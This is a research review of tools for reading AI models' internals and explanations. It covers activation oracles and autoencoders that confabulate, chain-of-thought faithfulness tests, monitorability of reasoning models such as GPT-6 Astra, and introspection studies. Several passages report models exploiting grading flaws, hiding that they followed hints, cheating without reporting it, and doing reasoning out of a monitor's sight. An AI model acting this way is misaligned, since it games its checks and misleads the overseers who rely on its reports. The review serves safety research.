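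They then ran the target on the sentence "My name is Thexyx Wyryx", collected the activations, and asked a verbalizer what his favourite food was. The sentence doesn't mention that food, Braiseroast, and the verbalizer had never trained on the biographies, so a correct answer would have to come from the target. Patchscopes and the LatentQA verbalizer both got every answer wrong, for all the people and all six facts about them.

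In another experiment, they reversed the roles. The verbalizer had trained on texts about invented people like Thexyx, and the target was an ordinary Llama model that had not. The right score is now zero, because the target has no such facts to report. But the LatentQA verbalizer named the expected answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question, and Patchscopes 24% to 50%. These are the results for favourite foods:

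| Which model had learned about the people | Score if the verbalizer reports only what the target knows | LatentQA | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target | Well above 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only the verbalizer | 0% | 45% | 38% |

The second experiment used a different set of people. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so lucky guesses account for some of the score. The rest is probably because the activation carries the person's name and the verbalizer supplies the food from its own training. An investigator who saw only the answer "Braiseroast" would wrongly conclude that the target knew about Thexyx.

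The zero in the first row is harder to interpret. The target could name Braiseroast when a prompt led up to it, but it may not retrieve that fact while processing "My name is Thexyx Wyryx". If it doesn't, no verbalizer could find the answer in the activations. Even if the activations did contain the answer, the verbalizer would have to produce a word it had never seen.

Li and colleagues also used a larger set of 200 people, training both the target and the verbalizer on the invented world but testing only on people who were new to the verbalizer. The LatentQA verbalizer averaged 24%, and a probe trained on the target's activations averaged 25%. Because there were at most ten possible answers, these scores suggest that the activations contain some information about the facts, but not much. Li and colleagues think the improvement from zero shows that a verbalizer may need the same training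 data as its target, but it may be enough for the verbalizer to learn the vocabulary.

They also tested a version with ordinary names and words, shuffling the facts between people. For example, Mohammad Aziz's country was Pakistan in the original biographies and France in the shuffled ones. After the target had trained on the shuffled biographies, the LatentQA verbalizer named the shuffled country 3% of the time and the original country 94% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute this to the verbalizer's own associations with the names. However, the target started out with the same associations, and its activations may still have contained them. The verbalizer could therefore have correctly reported that the target connected the name with Pakistan, but missed what the target had learned about France.

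### Facts and secrets that oracles did recover

The activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues did better on a similar test, although they were trained only on activations from the original models. They answered about 14% of questions correctly for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

One difference is the vocabulary. The original dataset wasn't public, so Karvonen and colleagues built their own and used only the shuffled version. In their example, Ahmed Hassan comes from Italy and likes jollof rice, so the oracle has to find an unexpected combination but never needs an unfamiliar word. This probably explains part of the gap between 14% and zero, but it can't explain all of it, because Li and colleagues' LatentQA verbalizer averaged only about 3% to 4% on Li's own shuffled version.

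The oracles also had broader training, and accuracy on the open models rose as Karvonen and colleagues added more kinds of training task. But Haiku's result was about the same with every training mixture, so something else must account for its 35%. The two studies used different models, with up to 70 billion parameters in the later one, and Karvonen and colleagues accepted some synonyms as correct. No one has tested the effect of each difference separately.

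The oracles' results for open models are well above 5%, which is about what an untrained model scored when reading the activations. Always naming the same food would typically score 3% to 5%, because often only three to five of the 100 people shared an answer. However, a trained oracle might be better than an untrained one at guessing common answers.

Guessing is a much less likely explanation for the 21% success rate in the guessing game, because each of the 20 target models had a different secret word that appeared neither in its training data nor in the prompt. This result is the study's best evidence that a verbalizer can report something only the target contains. In an easier test, the target had learned to tailor its answers to a male or female user and to deny knowing the user's gender. The oracle identified the gender correctly 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

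The low scores on the biographies may be partly due to weaknesses in the target models. The fine-tuned targets correctly answered more than 80% of open questions about the people, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, barely better than chance. For Llama and Qwen, the oracles did better on the yes-or-no questions than the targets did. The activations therefore seem to contain information that the targets can't use in every question format.

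Li and colleagues' work does not show that verbalizers only ever report the prompt or their own knowledge. But someone using an oracle on a real model wants to know whether a particular answer is true. If 14% of its answers are correct, the user can't identify them by how confident they sound, because the wrong ones sound the same.

### A word the oracle fails to report

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on activations from the model under investigation can make the oracle worse at finding what that model hides. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B for the guessing game, each with one of five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag and book), and trained oracles on activations from different copies. The results were clearest for copies that would give hints and had been trained only on the game.

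| Model whose activations the oracle trained on | Secret word named correctly |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

These are averages over five situations, including some where the target wrote uninformative text or answered an unrelated request. When the targets had instead learned to refuse questions about the secret, every oracle did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

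The drop from 94% to 71% shows that training oracles on a fine-tuned model did some general damage, but the further drop to 35% is specific to the hidden word. Bersia and Gaintseva confirmed this with a target that hid both "leaf" and "moon". Oracles trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and oracles trained on the "moon" model did the reverse.

The oracle's activations apparently still contained information about the secret word. Probes could identify the word from them far more often than the 20% expected by chance, though the probes may partly have recognized which fine-tuned model the input came from. In the oracle's later layers, the word became less and less likely as an output. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 only, the word's probability rose again, which suggests that fine-tuning had changed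 how the oracle turned the information into an answer.

The experiments don't establish why this happens. A plausible reason is that the oracle learns to ignore traces of the secret word, because they are present in almost all of the activations it trains on, whatever the question, and don't help it answer correctly. If so, the problem could affect any persistent trait of a target, including a hidden goal, but the evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and five words.

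An auditor might also miss the blind spot after testing such an oracle on models with other secrets, finding that it identifies most of them, and concluding that it works. Training the oracle on an earlier version of the target, as Karvonen and colleagues did, appears safer if that version is available. Comparing oracles trained in different ways would be better still.

### How many of the claims are false

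Researchers evaluate natural language autoencoders by counting confabulations, which are fluent and specific claims that nothing in the target model or its input supports. The share of correct answers is not a suitable measure because these autoencoders produce long descriptions without being asked a question.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the resulting descriptions into claims and check them against the texts. The texts supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% about named entities and 24% about specific details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description had the correct subject but also included a false claim that the text referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a source that does not appear in the passage. Most false claims were related to the text in this way.

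They looked for signs that could help a reader recognize the true claims, and one was repetition. They generated descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims about the final token were more likely to be true if they had also appeared at earlier tokens. Repetition is useful evidence, but the ten descriptions are not independent. The same verbalizer writes them all from activations that have much in common, so it can make the same mistake in every one.

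The other sign comes from deleting a claim and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes. On average, deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and among the false claims, deleting those related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The results for individual claims were noisy, so they are a weak check at best.

Further training did not make the descriptions more accurate, although one would expect it to if true claims help the reconstruction more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant, while Lek and colleagues found that it rose in the three open models they trained. In the four open models for which Anthropic had released autoencoders, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of claims. For example, one text states that the singer Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn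 Grizzell, but the description gives his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then his last name as Scott Gellell, then his full name as Tracy Ellzell.

These percentages measure whether a description matches the input, but an auditor needs to know whether it is true of the model. If a description correctly stated that the model was planning a rhyme it had not yet written, a judge who saw only the text so far could count the claim as unsupported. Some of the claims counted in the 76% to 93% may therefore be true of the model. But people can check claims about the input against the text, and they usually can't do this for the claims they most want to rely on, which are about a model's beliefs or intentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their results cover only claims about the input. When a tool gets three quarters of the checkable details wrong, it seems unwise to trust its claims about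 beliefs or intentions without other evidence.

Oracles also confabulate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their own oracles about a response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, and it invented an explanation of why users would choose "C4YOURSELF" as a memorable name. The researchers consider it an advantage that an autoencoder receives no question to build such a story around.

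### Training from false descriptions

The warm start described in the previous section teaches the verbalizer to imitate summaries that Claude wrote from the text. An experiment published in August 2026 tested what happens when those summaries are false. The researchers used Anthropic's released code to train two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B. One started from normal summaries. For the other, they told Claude to make every statement false. Given an announcement of a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

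After the training ended, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the descriptions of 1,000 new texts. A claim counted as "plausible" if it was true of the text, which is stricter than the usual sense of sounding right.

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
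| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from false summaries almost caught up in reconstruction, but more than 99% of its claims were false. Denamganaï had already shown, with the argument about consistent relabelling, that a high score doesn't guarantee true descriptions. This experiment shows that ordinary training can produce an autoencoder with a good score and almost no true claims.

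Most of the score might come from a few true words at the end of the description. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it made up everything else, and the verbalizers learned to do the same. An autoencoder trained on only the final paragraph of each summary, the part about the last token, explained 0.67 of the variance. The false claims could also contribute to the score if they vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to use.

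Training removed some kinds of unwanted content. When the researchers added a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed to every summary, it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. A sentence that is always the same gives the reconstructor no information and takes up space in a description of limited length. So training might also remove an irrelevant opinion that a verbalizer had picked up from Claude. But it may not remove a false claim that changes with the activation, because such a claim can help reconstruction.

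The experiment used a fairly old 7-billion-parameter model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's configuration. Its normal autoencoder was also much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so both sets of descriptions being compared were poor. A stronger verbalizer might recover more fully from a false start. But the larger model provides separate support for the main conclusion, because the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 explained less of the variance (0.61) and made far more accurate claims.

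### Changing what training rewards

If the reconstruction score is part of the problem, one could change it. Flow-NLA (Lek et al., September 2026) does this by also giving the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation.

In the earlier example, the activation could be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). Suppose it is (1, 0). The description "the second number is zero" did not improve the old score, because it left two opposite candidates. Now suppose the noisy copy is (0.5, 0.5), which is equally close to (1, 0) and (0, 1). Without a description, the best estimate is about halfway between them, with a squared error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The description rules out (0, 1), and the copy is much closer to (1, 0) than to (−1, 0), so the reconstructor can choose (1, 0) with an error near zero. The verbalizer therefore earns a reward for a true and useful statement.

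Flow-NLA only slows the growth in unsupported claims, so developers might also penalize claims that the source text doesn't support. Lek and colleagues point out that this would favour descriptions of the text over information that can only come from the activations. A verbalizer trained this way might make fewer false claims but also give readers of the transcript less new information.

### Designing a test that isolates the target

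A convincing test should change what the target knows and keep everything else the same. For example, one could fine-tune two copies of a model on biographies of Maria Silva that differ only in her favourite food, pizza in one and ramen in the other. Both copies would then process the sentence "My name is Maria Silva", and the same oracle, trained on neither, would answer the same question about each. The target's contribution is

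P(oracle answers "pizza" | pizza copy) − P(oracle answers "pizza" | ramen copy)

If the oracle outputs "pizza" 30% of the time for the first copy and 22% for the second, 8 percentage points depend on what the target learned. The other 22 could come from the name, the popularity of pizza or the oracle's own training. Repeating the test with many people and foods would show whether the difference is reliable. Li and colleagues suggest a related test that uses inputs on which the target and the verbalizer would give different answers, to see whether the target's activations change the verbalizer's output.

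The experiment should include a copy of the target model that was given no text about Maria Silva. A good oracle would output "can't tell" for this copy, and how often it names a food instead indicates how much to trust its other answers.

A reader that receives only the text should also get the same number of attempts as one that receives the activations. In Li and colleagues' test with shuffled facts, Patchscopes got 24% right on sports and 27% on board games, but a model without any activations got 19% on both when it was given 32 attempts per question. Researchers should also choose the wording of the questions and the tokens to read before they see the answers. For their secret-keeping tests, Karvonen and colleagues used a separate set of prompts with known answers to choose the better of two wordings. An auditor looking for an unknown secret wouldn't have such a set.

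If the oracle fails, the next step is to check whether the activations contain the information. A probe would show that they do if it can tell the pizza copies from the ramen copies for people it was not trained on. An oracle with different training might also find the information, as in Bersia and Gaintseva's experiments. If neither succeeds, the target may not retrieve the fact when it processes that sentence.

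Success would show that the activation contains the fact and that the oracle can report it. Testing whether the target uses the fact requires an intervention. An experimenter could replace the relevant part of the pizza copy's activation with the corresponding part from the ramen copy, then ask the target what Maria Silva likes to eat. If the answer changes to ramen, the oracle was reporting information that the target uses to answer.

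## Experiments on whether models state their real reasons

Changing the prompt is often enough to test a model's own explanations and, unlike swapping activations, doesn't require access to the network's internals. If a change to the prompt changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention that change.

### Planting a cause in the prompt

Suppose an experimenter asks a model which planet has the shortest day: (A) Earth, (B) Jupiter, (C) Mars or (D) Saturn. The model correctly picks B. In a new conversation, the experimenter asks the same question but adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. The model now writes that giant planets spin much faster than rocky ones, that Saturn turns once in less than eleven hours, and that the answer is therefore D. Its claims about rotation are true, but its explanation leaves out the professor's opinion, which is the only difference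 between the two prompts.

A model can give different answers to the same question anyway, so researchers count over many questions. The evaluation in *CRoS* (2026) is typical. It keeps only questions that the model answers correctly on its own, then adds hints that point to a wrong answer. Another model reads the reasoning and judges whether it acknowledges the hint's influence. The score is

faithfulness = (switches to the hinted answer that acknowledge the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

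Suppose a model gets 600 questions right without hints. With hints, it switches to the hinted answer on 120 of them, and its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 30 of those cases. The score is 30/120, or 25%. The other 480 questions don't count, because the model didn't switch to the hinted answer. If 20 of the 120 switches would have happened by chance, the hint caused only about 100, and the score should be closer to 30%. *CRoS* uses open-ended questions partly to avoid such chance switches, since a model with no options to choose from is unlikely to reach a particular wrong answer by chance.

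This design lets the experimenter know one real cause of the answer without having to understand the network, but it tests for only that cause. A model's explanation could correctly cite the professor's influence and still be wrong about everything else that affected the answer.

### Results since 2023

Miles Turpin and colleagues made the method well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the options in the example questions so that the correct answer was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 followed the pattern, and biases like this one lowered their accuracy by up to 36 percentage points on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The chains of thought gave other reasons for the wrong answers. Turpin and colleagues reviewed 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

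In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning at all. They cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes or replaced the text with filler, and checked whether the final answer changed. The answer changed often on some tasks and rarely on others, and on most tasks larger models depended less on the text. A chain of thought can pass this test and still fail the hint test. The paragraph about Saturn might lead the model to answer D, even though the model wrote about Saturn because of the professor.

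Developers then began to train models to reason at length before answering, which might have made the reasoning more complete. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two such models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. The rates were lower, 20% and 29%, for hints that involved something improper, such as exploiting the code that grades the answer. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

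*Lie to Me* (2026), which tested several model families, reports much higher figures, but such studies are hard to compare because the results depend on the judging method. One automated judge, a Claude Sonnet model, rated 69.7% of the reasoning faithful, while a second method that relied partly on keyword patterns rated 82.6% faithful. The two differed by 43 percentage points on hints that appeal to the user's opinion. *Lie to Me* also found that models acknowledged hints involving social pressure less often than hints that invited them to break rules, roughly the reverse of Anthropic's result. This finding could depend on the judge too, since the two methods differed most on the social hints. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) reports that the result also depends on where and how the cue appears. Current models therefore have no single rate of admitting to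 following hints, and the rise from 25% to 70% or more is not good evidence of progress.

Hint tests also become less useful as models improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this the vanishing signal problem. Stronger models rarely change their answers to follow a hint, and if a model does so on only five of 600 questions, its score is based on five transcripts. Anthropic acknowledged in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of whether a model's reasoning is faithful.

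Researchers can also look for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work in which frontier models answered "Yes" both to "Is X > Y?" and to "Is Y > X?". Each chain of thought may read well on its own, but the facts can't justify both answers, so something else must have influenced at least one of them. This shows that unfaithful reasoning also occurs without artificial hints, but it doesn't reveal the hidden cause, which hint experiments are good at identifying.

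### People also name plausible causes

Psychologists had found much the same in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking passers-by to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, they cited the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned the position, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

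Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to what caused their behaviour, and instead name whatever they believe would normally cause it. On this view, people are right about their reasons mostly when the real cause is also the plausible one. Part of their evidence was that outsiders who had only read a description of an experiment gave much the same explanations as the participants. If the participants had been reporting something only they could observe, their explanations should have been better than the outsiders' guesses.

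The human case suggests two tests for explanations from language models, though it doesn't show that models produce explanations the way people do. An explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a new case, and a model's own explanation should help more than an outsider's.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

Mayne and colleagues ran both tests on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. In their basic experiment, a model reads a short profile, such as one of a patient who may have heart disease, then gives a yes-or-no answer and explains it. A second model, the predictor, then predicts how the first model will answer for a similar profile, once without the explanation and once with it.

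Suppose the model diagnosed heart disease and wrote that the patient's age was decisive. If a second patient differs only in being 20 years younger, a predictor that has read the explanation should expect the diagnosis to change. If the explanation had mentioned only the chest pain, the predictor would probably expect the same diagnosis.

The measure of predictive gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

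NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of prediction errors that explanations remove. If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 30%. A score of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made the predictions worse.

The choice of altered questions matters a great deal. Mayne and colleagues discuss an earlier example in which a model compared the weights of a hummingbird and a pea to explain that the hummingbird is heavier. The predictor then had to say whether the model would think a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, which depends mostly on what the model believes about dollar bills. To avoid such cases, Mayne and colleagues used real records from seven datasets on health, business and ethics, and paired each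 record with one that differed in at most two features. This gave 7,000 pairs, and they averaged the results over five predictor models.

Explanations from every model made predictions more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or an NSG of 11% to 37%. The conclusion was the same when predictors read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for users. But the gain varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit to 43% for diabetes. Part of the remaining error is unavoidable, because a model that answers inconsistently can't be predicted perfectly. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 78%. The model's explanations achieved 36%, so inconsistency explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

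The second test gave more modest results. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average NSG for the three best models in each family.

| Family of the model that answered | Its own explanation | Another model's explanation | Advantage in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
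| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage was statistically clear in every family, even when the other model was stronger. However, the other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Another model, given the question and the answer, could therefore have written most of what makes these explanations useful.

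The small advantage that remains could arise even if the model doesn't observe its earlier computation. A model that generally gives weight to age will tend to use it in diagnoses and mention it in explanations, even if the part that writes the explanation has no record of how the model reached the diagnosis. Some of the advantage may also come from the chain of thought, which the outsider didn't have, but this can't explain the result for the Gemma models, which don't produce one.

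Prediction is a good test of whether an explanation is useful, but a weaker test of whether it describes the mechanism. Haiku's explanation that it carries the 1 would help someone predict its other sums, because the textbook method and the parallel routes usually give the same answer. Mayne and colleagues also studied only yes-or-no answers in situations where the models had no obvious reason to mislead anyone.

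*Would this change your answer?* reports a comparable test, in which predictors that could use interpretability tools on Qwen3-8B did no better than predictors that had only the transcript, whether or not the transcript included the model's reasoning.

### Reasoning that a model has to write down

A chain of thought that leaves out some causes of the model's answer can still be useful for monitoring, in which a person or another model reads it for signs of misbehaviour. A standard language model goes through its layers only once per token. If a calculation needs more successive steps than one pass allows, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. So if a harmful plan requires a long calculation, much of that calculation has to appear in the text.

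A model can follow the professor's opinion without any such calculation. The hint can make D more likely while the model is still reading the question, even if the model writes nothing about the professor. A chain of thought is therefore much more informative about work the model can't do without it than about what made it favor one answer.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0. A monitor can score well without a full explanation of the model's reasoning, because a single incriminating sentence may be enough to identify a bad case. OpenAI says in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that reading chains of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

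In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several leading developers and institutes recommended investing in chain-of-thought monitoring. They warned that it might be fragile, because developers could lose it by changing how they train or build their models.

The argument that necessary reasoning must be visible also has a gap. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from September 2026, points out that a task can require written reasoning without requiring incriminating reasoning. Someone plotting a revolution could use a notebook for train times without mentioning the revolution. Similarly, a model might write out the technical steps of a task but not its reason for doing them. Monitors would then have to infer the purpose from the steps.

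### What changed in autumn 2026

The commentary responded to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how hard a competition maths problem the model could solve without writing any reasoning, measuring difficulty by how long a problem takes a person. Astra succeeded half the time on problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that Astra's figure could be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

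*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* supports the size of the jump with a separate estimate of about 15 to 40 minutes, based on a wider range of tasks. The estimate is rough because Astra solved so many of the tasks. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in December AISI put the figure at about 40 minutes, compared with at most 6 for the models it had tested earlier. Misbehaviour that takes no more thought than this may now leave no trace in the text.

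Astra can also control what it writes in its chain of thought when instructed to. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, which tested whether models could follow a rule in their chain of thought, such as avoiding certain keywords. If models can't control what they write while reasoning, their reasoning is harder to fake. In the same kind of test six months later, Astra followed the rule in 60.9% of chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens. GPT-5.5 had managed this only 1.7% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%.

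In one example from the system card, Astra was asked which official people knew as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then gave the correct answer. The written reasoning contributed nothing to finding the name. The question was easy for a model that knew the fact, though, and models still have difficulty following such rules over long stretches of reasoning. The tests show what a model can do when told to, but AISI has no data on how common this is in ordinary use.

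Astra's reasoning is also harder to read than that of earlier models. AISI found it more compressed and more likely to contain unclear phrases, although people could generally understand it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside innocent-looking text. In one test, Astra had to solve maths problems secretly during a programming task. When the problems were too hard to solve without writing, a monitor that saw its reasoning and actions always detected this.

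People disagree about the cause of the decline. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI attributes it to greater intelligence, not to training pressure on the reasoning text or a change in architecture. The new architecture uses recurrent depth, which runs some layers repeatedly before the model writes a token and so allows more steps of unwritten calculation. The commentary argues that the drop is too large for intelligence alone to explain. It estimates that the earlier trend would have led to about 5 to 9 minutes of unwritten maths, not 30.

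Better text prediction seems to be part of the explanation. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that models with a better grasp of their training text can do more without written reasoning, as can models with some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI expects monitoring to become harder as models get more intelligent. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that better text prediction goes together with more unwritten reasoning. If so, developers can't fully avoid the problem by leaving the reasoning text alone, because they are all trying to improve text prediction, and that improvement weakens monitoring.

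Training might also make a model's chain of thought more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes rewarding a model when its chain of thought carries more information about its output. Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, for example because of training to evade a monitor, and monitoring improved in each case. But a chain of thought can predict the output without revealing what caused it. The paragraph about Saturn predicts the answer D perfectly without mentioning the professor, so this reward alone doesn't encourage a model to mention him.

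### Omission, invention and ignorance

When a model follows the professor and writes only about rotation, the hint test gives the same score whether the cause is omission, invention or ignorance. In omission, the model could have reported the hint but left it out. In invention, it wrote about rotation although rotation played no part in the answer. In ignorance, the process that wrote the explanation had no information about the hint's effect.

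Transcripts show that models sometimes leave out information they had. *Lie to Me* found that models often acknowledged a hint in their chain of thought and then left it out of the answer the user sees. Failing to report cheating may be another example. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models didn't reliably report it when asked. They also often didn't reason about cheating in their chains of thought, which makes it harder to tell whether they could have reported it.

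Training can cause a model to leave its real reasons out of its written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, which analyses a small experimental run in which training put pressure on the reasoning text. The model increasingly exploited flaws in how its work was graded, and the share of these exploits that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a similar run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, the model went on mentioning them about as often as before, so the pressure itself probably taught the model to leave them out.

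An invented reason is easiest to expose when the explanation states a general principle, because the principle can be applied to another case. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue and said it was following the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so it can't have based both answers on that principle. In 5% to 15% of all their cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

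Models seem to give these misleading explanations mostly because they don't know their own reasons, rather than to hide socially unacceptable ones. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the altered profile had a different education or occupation, while changes of sex, race or age made no difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant information. The moral dilemmas were a partial exception, because misleading explanations were slightly more likely when social values changed.

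Developers can change what they reward so that a model less often omits reasons it has information about, but no reward will make it report a reason it has no information about. Developers would have to find that reason themselves, by altering the prompt or intervening on the network.

Asking a model whether the professor's hint influenced it won't show whether its explanation left out an influence it could detect or one it couldn't. The hint is in the prompt, so the model could answer yes on that basis alone. A fairer test would include questions on which the model would have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it answers yes in 60% of cases where the hint changed its answer and 55% of cases where it didn't. Its answers would then reveal very little about the hint's effect and would mostly reflect the hint's presence in the prompt. Even a large difference would need to be compared with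 the results from another model reading the same transcripts, since that model might be able to infer from a question's difficulty whether the hint was needed.

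## Experiments on whether models can observe their own internal states

Since 2024, researchers have tested whether models have privileged access to their own internal states, mostly by comparing a model's reports about itself with what a second model can work out about the first. Some results are positive, but people disagree about whether any of them show introspection.

### What would count as introspection

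Sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, is a good example of the disagreement. If a model gives "grey" a probability of 80% and "huge" 20% at the standard temperature of 1, the split becomes 94% to 6% at 0.5 and 67% to 33% at 2.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comșa and Shanahan had a Gemini model write a sentence about elephants, and the model correctly judged from that sentence whether its sampling temperature was high or low. They count this as introspection because their "lightweight" definition only requires a report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes.

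In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that someone who learns of a fever by looking at a thermometer isn't introspecting. They asked four GPT and Gemini models for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at sampling temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second test, models judged the temperature used for their own sentences no better than other models did, and none did better than chance. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) also concludes that the reports rely on surface cues anyone could use.

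This test would be hard for any model to pass, though, because the sampling software applies the temperature after the last layer. The network's activations therefore contain no information about the temperature until the sampled tokens become input. The results are a good reason to reject the lightweight definition, but only weak evidence about states that the network itself computes.

Song and colleagues propose that introspection must be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation is needed because anyone with the weights could eventually compute everything the model does.

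In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two requirements. The first is privileged access, and they show that a test can fail it even when the right answers come from the model's activations. In one test, earlier researchers sorted sentences into two groups by a model's activations, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did at least as well using only the input words, before any layer had processed them. When they based the labels on an arbitrary direction in activation space, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always choosing the more common label.

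Their second requirement is that the report comes from a representation of the model's own processing, such as "my answer was a guess". Suppose a program prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation passes a threshold. It might be right in every test, but it detects length, so it would be wrong about a long activation that nobody had altered. Singh and colleagues admit they have no direct test for this requirement. For people who want to rely on a model's reports, the requirement is mainly useful as a warning that a detector may fail in new situations. A detector that fell short of introspection could still be useful to them if they knew what triggers it.

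### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison between a model and an outsider. The researchers asked models questions such as what the second character of their output would be if they completed "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u", and it had to answer without writing any reasoning first.

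Models were bad at predicting their own behaviour without fine-tuning. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned a second model on the same examples. They then tested both models on datasets that neither had seen in training.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
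| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, had an advantage of less than one percentage point.

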